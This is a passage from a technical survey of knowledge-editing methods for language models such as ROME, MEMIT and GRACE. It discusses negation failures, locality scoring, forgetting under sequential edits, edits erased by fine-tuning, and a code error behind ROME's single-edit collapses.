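The tests covered nine locate-and-edit methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the edited answer exactly. The table gives MEMIT's scores on Llama 3 and the range of rectified efficacy across all nine methods. MQuAKE is a test set of questions that combine several facts, and WikiCounterfact is another collection of false statements.

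| Test set | PP | PN | NN | NP | Rectified, MEMIT | Rectified, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 | 15.8 to 26.1 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 | 6.2 to 10.7 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 | 16.4 to 27.3 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 | 36.7 to 51.2 |

On CounterFact, the MEMIT-edited model gave the new answer after "is not" in 69.4% of cases. Under the older probability comparison, the figure was 91.4%, and MEMIT's rectified efficacy fell to 7.0.

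A low rectified efficacy can mean that an edit had too broad an effect or hardly any, so the score should be read alongside its components. On Qwen2.5, MEMIT scored 5.0 on zsRE despite an ordinary efficacy of 96.5%, which suggests its edits had too broad an effect. EMMET scored 7.0 on WikiCounterfact because it rarely produced the new answer under any pairing (10.8% for PP).

### Does an edit install a shortcut?

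Liu and colleagues argue that editing resembles an adversarial attack. In a well-known attack, invisibly small changes to a picture of a panda make an image classifier label it a gibbon. The changes exploit a shortcut in the classifier and are unrelated to what a gibbon looks like. An editing method likewise searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective contains no examples where that output would be wrong. The edit can therefore succeed by linking "Darrieux" to "English" without representing the relation between them. Liu and colleagues consider this problem inherent in the approach and argue that better regularization cannot solve it.

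In the overlap formula, "not" leaves the key unchanged because it comes after the subject's name, so only later processing can distinguish "is" from "is not". The optimization fits the new value to the affirmative sentence alone, without requiring the later layers to treat the new answer differently after "not".

But an unconditional shortcut does not explain the results on WikiCounterfact. After an ordinary edit with any of the nine methods, the model gave the new answer to only 4.2% to 8.2% of negated prompts, even though "not" again left the key unchanged. Either the later layers used the negation in these cases, or something else about the prompts prevented the new answer. The paper's text says that hallucination is usually higher on WikiCounterfact, but its table shows the opposite.

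The study also lacks a baseline for unedited models, so it does not show how much of the confusion comes from editing. A fair comparison would take facts that the unedited model already knows and measure how often it completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so about as often as the edited model answers "English", the edited fact would hold up under negation no worse than an ordinary one. Sentences that end in "is not" have many possible continuations, and a model may choose the language it most associates with the actress despite the negation. The study does not test single edits either, so damage from the 2,000 accumulated edits may contribute to the confusion.

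*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a shortcut because it also tested unedited models. It used EVOKE, a set of 1,489 false edits, such as making Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. On prompts for a different fact about the same subject, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72.9% of cases after editing with MEMIT and 57.4% with ROME, compared with 2.2% before editing. On prompts about the same relation for a different subject, the rate with MEMIT was only 18.3%, compared with 10.4% before editing.

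Such an edit is tied much more closely to the subject than to the relation, as we would expect if all questions about a subject produce similar keys. But these figures come from comparing only two candidate answers, so they may overstate how often the model would write "Steve Jobs".

### Asking whether the new fact is true

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The right response after the edit was "true", so a model could not be marked correct for repeating the new answer. On Llama 3, MEMIT's efficacy on CounterFact was 98.2%, but the edited model called only 64.6% of the statements true. On Qwen2.5, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%.

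The two tasks require the same knowledge, but the statement appears inside a chat prompt with instructions for a strict fact-checker. This changes the text before the subject and therefore the key, so some edits may fail for the reasons described in earlier sections. Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally difficult, but do not test this with facts that the unedited model knows.

Their case selection also lowers the scores. They excluded statements that the model labelled true both before and after editing, because the edit may have made no difference there, but kept those it labelled true before editing and false afterwards. Among statements labelled true before editing, only failures could therefore count. They do not report how many cases this affected.

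### Edits in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an edited fact more opportunities to fail. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on zsRE. It could generate up to 1,024 tokens, and another language model judged whether its answer agreed with the correct one. The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 96% of the 250 cases checked.

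The table gives results for single edits, in percent. RECT is a locate-and-edit method that regularizes the update. SCR changes no weights; it retrieves the new fact and adds it to the prompt as text. The derived-questions column covers other names for the subject, reversed relations and reasoning from the new fact.

| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Derived questions | Unrelated questions |
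|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| RECT | 37.0 | 35.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 42.0 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 |

ROME scored 36.0% in Ren and colleagues' test, far below the 82.0% it reached on zsRE in Yang and colleagues' realistic test with Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different prompts, judges and types of model. Ren and colleagues used only the first 100 facts in the test set, but the margin of error, about nine points either way, is too small to explain the difference.

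Their case analysis suggests that an edited model can produce the correct next token but then return to the old fact in the reasoning that follows. In other cases, the model makes up plausible support for the new answer to keep its reasoning coherent, or stops addressing the original question. Ren and colleagues do not report how often each type of failure occurred.

Earlier results may explain why the old answer returns. If the model writes the old answer even once while reasoning, that answer becomes part of the context for later tokens, and Park and colleagues found that edits succeed less often when the context contains the old answer. Later mentions of the subject also follow different text, so they may produce keys that overlap less with the edited one.

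An edit changes one statement, but nothing else the model learned in training supports the new version. A model that has to justify it can only contradict itself or, as the ROME paper warned, make up support. Tests that ask for a short answer instead of a written justification miss this problem.

SCR's much higher scores show that 1,024 tokens were usually enough for an answer when the new fact was in the prompt. Edited models could still have reasoned for longer and run out of tokens. Repeated editing did more serious damage. After 10 edits with ROME, the model's average accuracy on mathematical and other reasoning tests had fallen by 2.7 points, and after 100 it was close to zero. AlphaEdit, a later method designed for long sequences, largely avoided this loss.

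### What counts as leaving other facts unchanged

Researchers also dispute how to score locality. CounterFact's original measure compares only two answers, so it can miss an edit that makes the model write a third. Yang and colleagues drew unrelated questions at random from zsRE and evidently measured how closely the edited model's answers matched the unedited model's. GRACE, which leaves the weights unchanged, scored 100% on this measure.

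With single edits on QAEdit in Llama 3 8B, ROME's locality was 98.2% under the usual protocol and 92.0% under the realistic one. For FT-M, a fine-tuning method, it fell from 91.7% to 61.0%. The usual protocol's lenient scoring therefore missed much of the damage from fine-tuning but only a little of the damage from ROME. However, locality was measured on random questions, which Meng and colleagues had already described as an insensitive test of damage.

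Ren and colleagues also define locality as agreement with the original model. By that definition, an unedited model should score 100%, but it scored 15.5%. The judge evidently compared the answers with the correct ones from the test set, so the score instead measures the model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

A locality of 15.5% is a perfect result here because it matches the unedited model. ROME's 3.0% is still a serious loss, and it is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that a single ROME edit leaves more than 90% of unrelated answers unchanged. The reasoning model may be more fragile, or the edit may have affected its ability to finish an answer within the limit. The accuracy score cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not reflect a change from one wrong answer to another.

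### Should a single edit be expected to generalize?

In response to the failure reports, Ye and colleagues argue that many tests require something an edit cannot guarantee. They call this expectation direct generalization. Under this expectation, a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft should immediately be able to complete "The founder of Microsoft was born in" with Jobs's birthplace. This is a multi-hop question because the answer combines two facts.

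Their argument concerns what an edit's training objective can determine. Let p be the distribution of texts that the edit asks the model to reproduce, and P the edited model's own distribution. The usual measure of how badly P fits p is

KL(p ‖ P) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / P(x)]

A text x outside the edit request has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so two models can fit the edit perfectly and still give opposite answers to the multi-hop question. The answer an edited model gives depends on the original weights, the choice of layer and the details of the optimization.

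One of these details is the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimization steps. Most locate-and-edit methods use 0.5, inherited from ROME and MEMIT, and then limit the length of the resulting vector. Ye and colleagues found that this makes the subject's internal vector abnormally long. In a variant of MEMIT, they lowered the rate to 0.01, which brought the vectors back to a normal length. The variant also outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a method with three added constraints against overfitting, on every measure they compared. So the learning rate can matter more than added constraints, and some of the overfitting in published results may be avoidable.

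The identifiability argument is sound but very general. Edit requests don't contain paraphrases either, yet ROME and MEMIT scored between 95% and 99% on EVOKE's paraphrases in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Edits can therefore generalize without a guarantee. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't excuse failure, because users will ask about a fact in wordings that no edit request contains.

Ye and colleagues propose instead that the edit need only supply one fact, which the model can combine with others. They put EVOKE's multi-hop questions to edited chat models as ordinary user messages and let the models answer freely. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact, and they converted the averages to a 0–100 scale. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4 before editing, 55.0 after an edit with ROME and 52.0 after one with MEMIT. Mistral 7B scored 5.0 before editing, 64.6 with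 ROME and 57.6 with MEMIT. The newer Qwen3.5 9B scored 65.8 with ROME.

These are average ratings, not success rates. With ROME on Qwen3.5, 56.7% of the answers received the top rating and 24.2% received zero. In 81.3% of the correct answers, the model reasoned step by step, first naming the edited fact and then using it. The written reasoning therefore often helped the model apply an edit, whereas Ren and colleagues found that it tended to bring back the old fact. The two studies used different models and test sets, and the analysis of reasoning steps covers only correct answers, so it cannot show how often reasoning undid an edit.

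Ye and colleagues' results weaken the claim that models cannot reason with edited facts at all. The shortcut problem remains unresolved, because the edits that supported multi-hop answers also made the new answer more probable as a reply to other questions about the subject. Ye and colleagues did not test those other questions in the chat format.

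## A thousand edits in a row: forgetting in GPT-J and later models

Most of the tests described so far applied one edit to a fresh model. But facts keep changing, so anyone relying on editing in practice would have to edit the same model many times. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited a model up to 2,000 times in a row and tested it throughout.

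### How they tracked the damage

The researchers drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact records and used ROME to edit them into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. Using four samples let them distinguish general patterns from the effects of one particular order. No subject occurred twice in a sample, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. MEMIT's main run, in GPT-J, extended one of the samples to 2,000 edits. The baselines were MEND and a constrained form of fine-tuning applied to the layer that ROME edits.

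After each edit, they scored it on CounterFact's efficacy, paraphrase and locality metrics. About every ten edits, they also counted how many earlier successful edits the model had lost and tested it on four language tasks, each with 200 test examples. The model had to judge whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences were paraphrases, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a sentence was grammatical.

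### Gradual loss, then sudden failure

ROME's new edits succeeded almost every time until the model reached a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run. Before that point, locality fell steadily, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and its scores on the language tasks gradually declined. Gupta and colleagues call this phase gradual forgetting.

At the breaking point, the model lost almost all its earlier edits and could no longer do any of the four tasks, and new edits began to fail. The paper calls this catastrophic forgetting, an established term for a neural network's sudden loss of an old skill when it learns a new one. With ROME, the trigger was a disabling edit, which would have broken an unedited model too.

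Testing only the newest edit would have missed the gradual phase. This may be why ROME seems to last longer here than in the MEMIT paper, where it was clearly degrading by 32 edits. Meng and colleagues scored all the edited facts at the end of a sequence, including those the model had since forgotten.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. With MEMIT, GPT-J failed suddenly after about 1,400 edits, and it lost only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. GPT-J kept its scores on the language tasks until then, whereas GPT-2 XL did not and lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed. MEMIT's disadvantage was that some new edits failed from the start.

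The baselines did worse. Constrained fine-tuning inserted every new fact but retained only a few earlier ones at any time, and MEND lost its earlier edits almost immediately.

These thresholds are rough because the range from 100 to 1,000 comes from a few runs, and with 200 examples per task, a change of a few points could be chance. MEMIT also ran without its usual batches. Later work traced many of ROME's sudden collapses to an error in its released code, which these runs used.

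### Why lost edits are evidence of poor locality

Every fact in a sample has a different subject, so if each edit changed only its own fact, the 500th edit would have no effect on the first. By the overlap formula, each later edit also changes the output for the first fact's key, in proportion to the overlap between the two facts' keys. Each change can be small, but if enough of them add up, the output moves so far from the value installed by the first edit that the model gives the old answer again.

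The usual locality score doesn't measure the loss of earlier edits well, because it is based on close neighbors of the most recently edited subject, while the earlier edits are a random selection of facts. Meng and colleagues expected an edit to affect mainly similar subjects, so losses among randomly chosen facts point to a wider effect.

On the other hand, an edited fact may be easier to lose than an ordinary one. It depends on a change to one or a few matrices, and on CounterFact it competes with the original answer, which the model may still store elsewhere. The rate at which edits disappear could therefore overstate how fast the model loses what it learned in training.

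### How many edits later models withstand

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, ran sequences of CounterFact edits on newer models and measured general abilities on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The models had to write out their answers, so a model that produced no usable text could score zero, even though guessing would earn about 25%. The table gives MMLU scores in percent by number of edits. PMET is a successor of MEMIT, and KN is the older method that searches for individual neurons.

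| Method and model | Unedited | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| ROME, Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0.0 | – | – |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PMET, Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
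| PMET, Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KN, Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Performance on arithmetic, common-sense questions and a set of harder reasoning tasks changed in much the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that most methods are suitable for a few dozen edits at most.

How many edits a model can take depends on the model as well as the method. PMET left Llama 2 almost unharmed after 1,000 edits but destroyed Mistral's abilities within 20. Li and colleagues measured general abilities but not whether the edits worked, so a method that barely changed the model would look as safe as PMET did on Llama 2.

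Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, also found the two-phase pattern in Llama 2 7B. When they edited layer 25 with ROME, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 49.6% to 44.6% after 100 edits and 38.8% after 200, then to 1.2% after 500.

Serious damage can go unnoticed even in the gradual phase. Lin and colleagues checked the quality of the edited model's text by having another language model compute its perplexity, which rose from 7.6 after one edit to 31 after 75 and 9,830 after 100. The model could still reach 44.6% accuracy after 100 edits because the test supplied eight solved examples and counted only the first token of the answer, so the model could pick the right letter without being able to write a sensible sentence.

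Li and colleagues also report that a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, but their evidence is thin. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama 2 fell from 30.2% to 24.7% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The results on hate-speech detection are harder to use. Many heavily edited models scored either 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%, as one would expect if each model gave every text the same label. These scores therefore reflect collapse rather than a change in how the models handle harmful content.

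### Ten thousand edits, one by one

Li and colleagues then applied 10,000 CounterFact edits in sequence with ROME, MEMIT and PMET. The edited models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect.

In the MEMIT paper, by contrast, GPT-J absorbed as many edits in a single batch. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that whether edits are made together or in sequence matters as much as how many there are. Lin and colleagues tested this directly by varying MEMIT's batch size from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 2 7B. For the same total number of edits, larger batches did less damage. But batching helps only if the corrections can wait, and a model that needs regular updates will still go through a sequence of batches.

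### Do size and instruction tuning protect a model?

Li and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that larger models withstand editing better. They tested six models from the Pythia family, which were trained alike and range from 160 million to 12 billion weights. After ten ROME edits, the models with about 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights still scored 25.5% and 22.7% on MMLU, while the 6.9 and 12 billion models had fallen to 1.9% and 2.6%. By 50 edits, ROME had reduced all six scores to about zero. With MEMIT, no model declined noticeably within 100 edits. Even the unedited models scored near the level of guessing on MMLU, so the test could detect a collapse but hardly any smaller loss.

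In Lin and colleagues' tests with ROME, Llama 2 13B retained more of its programming and multilingual abilities than the 7B version. Both models declined at the same rate on MMLU and common-sense questions.

The evidence is also mixed on whether instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into a chat model, helps a model withstand editing. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's arithmetic score fell from 14.4% to 9.9% in the base version but only from 20.3% to 18.5% in the chat version. In Mistral, the instruction-tuned version did worse, scoring zero on every benchmark after 100 MEMIT edits, while the base version still scored 24.6% on MMLU.

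Li and colleagues' ROME results for the two versions of Llama 2 are suspiciously alike. The unedited models differ by about six points on arithmetic, but after a single edit both score 15.3%. Lin and colleagues found that instruction tuning slowed the decline on knowledge questions but not on programming or multilingual tasks.

### Leaving the weights alone

If rewriting weights causes the damage, an editor could store new facts separately. GRACE does this with a codebook attached to one layer. The codebook holds a key for each edit, taken from the vector that enters the layer, and a value that makes the model give the new answer. For an incoming vector h, the layer's output is

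output = stored value of the nearest key, if the distance from h to that key is less than ε; otherwise the layer's normal output

In GRACE, the radius ε sets how close a prompt must be to an edited one for the stored value to replace the normal output. The effect of an edit therefore stops at a fixed distance, whereas in ROME it fades gradually as keys become less similar.

Lin and colleagues inserted 100 zsRE facts one by one into Llama 2 7B. The table shows the results in percent. The general abilities score is an average over eight benchmarks, and the unedited model scored 32.7%.

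| Method | General abilities | Each edit, tested immediately | All edits, tested at the end | All edits, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18.3 | 93.3 | 52.3 | 49.5 |
| MEMIT | 3.1 | 87.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEND | 3.2 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 32.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 30.2 |

MEMIT shows most clearly why the time of testing matters. It inserted most facts but had lost almost all of them by the end. It also did worse than ROME here and failed much earlier than in Gupta and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J.

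GRACE preserved the model's general abilities and retained nearly every edit, but the edits worked only with the original wording. A model edited with the name of Apple's CEO could fail to give it when prompted with "Who leads Apple as CEO?" Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in single edits.

A larger radius would let GRACE match more rewordings, but according to Lin and colleagues it also harms general abilities, because the stored values then replace the normal output for unrelated text. Yan and colleagues' bounds describe the same trade-off in ROME. With a small radius, GRACE avoids the damage caused by long editing sequences but fails on reworded questions.

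Li and colleagues report almost the opposite. In their results, Llama 2 7B scored zero on every benchmark after 100 edits with GRACE, but its scores did not fall after 1,000 edits with MEND. Other evidence supports Lin and colleagues on both methods. Yang and colleagues found that GRACE left the answers to unrelated questions unchanged, and Gupta and colleagues found that MEND failed almost immediately in GPT-J. Li and colleagues' results may contain a mix-up, because their text lists MEND in one place among the methods that degrade badly.

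### Several edits to one subject

Gupta and colleagues never edited the same subject twice, but in practice several facts about a subject often change together. A footballer who changes clubs may also move to another city and get a new coach. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set for such cases, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. One record changes the location, release year and running time of the film *Double Xposure*.

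A first experiment used MEMIT to edit CounterFact facts in GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits fixed while dividing them among fewer subjects. Efficacy and paraphrase scores fell as the number of edits per subject rose from one to three. Locality and perplexity stayed the same, so the edits were interfering with each other rather than damaging the model as a whole.

On the new test set, ROME, MEMIT and PMET all did clearly worse when the edits shared a subject, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. Duan and colleagues then compared sequences that differed in whether the last edit concerned the same subject as the first. When it did, the first edit scored much lower, which shows that the later edit interfered with the earlier one.

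A later ROME edit can make the model forget an earlier one about the same person because the two facts have almost the same key. Duan and colleagues measured a cosine similarity close to 1 between such keys. W can return only one value for a key, and ROME fits that value to the later fact without requiring it to support the earlier one as well.

Putting both edits in one batch doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that two facts share the key k and need the changes r₁ and r₂ in the output of W. MEMIT's formula for one layer then changes the output for k by

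(r₁ + r₂) × s / (1 + 2s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

When s is large, this is close to the average of r₁ and r₂, so each fact gets about half of the change it needs and half of the change meant for the other fact. Duan and colleagues also observed the interference in batches but don't propose a fix.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting its facts by editing. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the edits survive fine-tuning, using 254 combinations of models, editing methods, test sets and forms of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data, such as multiple-choice questions on common sense, was unrelated to the edited facts.

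The table shows the success rate (%) of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA freezes them and trains small added matrices, and DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Model and method | Before | LoRA | DoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
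| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning usually removed some edits, but the number varied widely between models. Full fine-tuning did almost no harm to edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2. With 10,000 edits in GPT-J, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0% after LoRA fine-tuning. For the same case, Cheng and colleagues state that 25.27% of the successful edits failed after fine-tuning. This is inconsistent with the drop in success rate, which requires at least 44% of them to fail.

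A change in answering style may explain part of the loss. On zsRE the model has to produce the new answer, and training on multiple-choice questions could make it answer in a different form. The CounterFact score only compares the probabilities of two answers, and often fell less. After 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA lowered success by 30.1 points on zsRE and 4.8 on CounterFact.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors and found that fine-tuning moved them further than editing did, across all layers and in a direction largely unrelated to the edit's. They suggest this broad shift overwrites the small, local change made by an edit.

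The paper reports that, surprisingly, fine-tuning only some of Llama 2's layers erased more edits than fine-tuning all of them. This looks like an error. For AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits, the comparison gives success rates after all-layer fine-tuning of 98.0% for 100 edits and 90.6% for 1,000, but the main results list these figures under GPT-2 XL. The corresponding rates for Llama 2 with LoRA and DoRA are between 52.4% and 66.0%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers left success rates of 66.0% and 57.8%, so it probably didn't erase more edits than fine-tuning all layers.

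Fine-tuning does not reliably restore the original fact either. In one case, an edit had changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Developers who want to keep their corrections therefore have to retest them after fine-tuning and redo any that were lost. Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to remove false facts that someone has planted in a model, since more than 80% of the 1,000 zsRE edits in GPT-J survived every form of fine-tuning.

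## Single edits that destroy a model, and the coding error behind them

When GPT-J suddenly failed after a few hundred ROME edits, the accumulated changes could have passed some limit, or the last edit could have been harmful by itself. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested this in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* by making those last edits first, on a fresh GPT-J. The edits still broke the model. On average, they moved the layer's weights a normalized distance of 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ from their original values, about 400 times as far as normal edits did (8.156 × 10⁻⁷).

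The disabling edits mentioned in the previous section were successes by the usual measure, since the model produced the new answer, but it could do little else. One collapsed GPT-J continued a sentence about the language spoken in Kentucky by repeating "Finnish" over and over.

With MEMIT, unlike ROME, the edit at which the model collapsed during a sequence did no such harm when it was made first. Gupta and colleagues therefore called disabling edits a fundamental limitation of ROME. They conjectured that a model stores each fact across several layers, so forcing the whole change into one layer makes the model unstable.

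### A search through all of CounterFact

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, independently found the same phenomenon and measured how common it is. They used ROME to make each of CounterFact's 21,919 edits on a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. Running benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they computed each edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. To check this shortcut, they made 23 edited versions of each model whose perplexity varied widely, and found that task scores fell as perplexity rose.

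ROME caused a collapse in 77 cases on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama 2. The table shows the worst case for each model, with task scores in percent. In PIQA, the model chooses between two answers to a question about everyday physics. In HellaSwag, it chooses among four endings to a short text, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
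|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 40.0 → 25.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 49.5 → 26.2 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 57.1 → 26.1 | 68.1 → 0.1 |
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues ran the same search on MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning, and repeated it on zsRE. They report single-edit collapses only for ROME on CounterFact, though KN, which they tested separately on 1,000 records, also broke models frequently.

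Even 85 cases are less than 0.4% of the test set, so they hardly affect an average over thousands of edits. The standard scores can also miss a collapse after an individual edit. When an edit made Microsoft the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score, although its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA score was close to chance. After a harmless edit about Vanderbilt University, locality was zero, although perplexity and PIQA stayed normal. Each locality score is based on a few short completions, which are weak evidence of whether the model can still write.

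These rare edits matter more in a sequence, because one is enough to ruin the model. If the CounterFact edits were applied in random order, the first of GPT-J's 85 harmful edits would come at about the 255th position on average, and the first of GPT-2 XL's 77 at about the 281st. Both positions fall within the range of 100 to 1,000 edits in which Gupta and colleagues saw models break.

### What the harmful edits have in common

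Yang and colleagues collected the harmful edits in a set called HardCF, which has only 107 entries because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J mostly collapsed on the same facts. In nearly all of these facts, the subject is one common word at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the", "Xbox is a product of" or "Minecraft, created by". Llama 2 collapsed on different facts, whose subjects end with a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." or "Bandai Co., Ltd."

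The content of the new fact doesn't seem to matter. A false edit placing Ireland in Antarctica broke GPT-J, but so did a true one stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. Equally false edits about subjects with longer names, such as one stating that the jazz musician Jon Larsen performs opera, did no damage.

Yang and colleagues then made all 107 hard edits in sequence on one model, and 107 randomly chosen normal edits on another. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, which had a perplexity of 37.25 and a LAMBADA score of 68.1% before editing:

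| Method | Perplexity, normal | Perplexity, hard | LAMBADA, normal | LAMBADA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.5 | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 | 49.2 | 0.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model with either set, while ROME and MEMIT did so only with the hard one. Even so, the sequence of normal edits with MEMIT lowered the model's score by 19 points on LAMBADA and from 18.6% to 1.2% on Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that ROME and MEMIT both preserve the model's capabilities on normal edits is therefore too generous to MEMIT.

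Across the three models, almost every method caused collapse within 60 hard edits. One exception was MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, which ended at a perplexity of 72.9, but only 23 of its 107 edits worked. The other was fine-tuning on GPT-J, which raised perplexity fivefold without passing the threshold.

To give later researchers a larger stress test, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write false statements that began with well-known single words, such as "Tesla's founder is Gates." Of the 1,392 statements, they kept the 469 that each made GPT-2 XL collapse after a single ROME edit, and named the set HardEdit. Applying these edits in sequence caused severe damage with nearly every combination of method and model. However, HardEdit contains no normal edits for comparison, and 469 edits in a row are enough to cause damage with some methods, whatever the facts are. The statements were also chosen specifically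 because they caused failures with ROME, which became a problem once researchers knew why those failures happened.

### Two keys where the formula has one

The *Butterfly Effect* study showed that the weights of the edited layer had changed far more in a collapsed Llama 2 than in a stable one, but it did not explain why. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli investigated the cause in *Rebuilding ROME*. They first examined ROME's optimization objective and found nothing that would make some updates so large. They then compared the released code with the published formula.

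The formula uses a single key k, the average over random prefixes. The program computes this average in one step, but in a later step it runs the bare editing prompt and takes the subject's key from there. Calling this second, unprefixed key kₒ, the program's update is

ΔW = (v − Wkₒ)(kᵀC⁻¹) / (kᵀC⁻¹kₒ)

where the published formula has k in place of kₒ. For most facts the two keys are similar and the substitution is harmless. Take C as the identity matrix and k = (1, 0). If kₒ = (0.95, 0.31), the divisor is 0.95 instead of 1, and the update grows by about 5%.

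But suppose that kₒ = (0.01, 1). The divisor is then 0.01, which makes the update about a hundred times larger. On the edited prompt itself this goes unnoticed, because the small number cancels:

ΔW kₒ = (v − Wkₒ) × 0.01 / 0.01 = v − Wkₒ

The edited W returns exactly v for kₒ, so the edit counts as a success. Every other key k′ receives the change multiplied by (kᵀk′) / 0.01, so a key that overlaps with k by only 0.1 gets ten times the intended change instead of a tenth of it.

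In the toy model from the first section, W had the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), and the new value was (0, 1). A correct edit moved the output for an unrelated fact with key (0.1, 0.995) from (0.60, 0) to (0.50, 0.10), which left its answer unchanged. With the faulty divisor, the output becomes about (−4.5, 10). The unrelated fact now gets the new answer by a wide margin, and the output vector is more than ten times its normal length. Errors of this size throughout a prompt would give the later layers unusable input.

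In Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, much the same team that had collected the hard cases independently found the same inconsistency. They compared HardCF with 1,000 normal edits and measured the two parts of the update separately:

| Model | Divisor, normal | Divisor, collapse | Numerator, normal | Numerator, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 79.91 | 168.55 |
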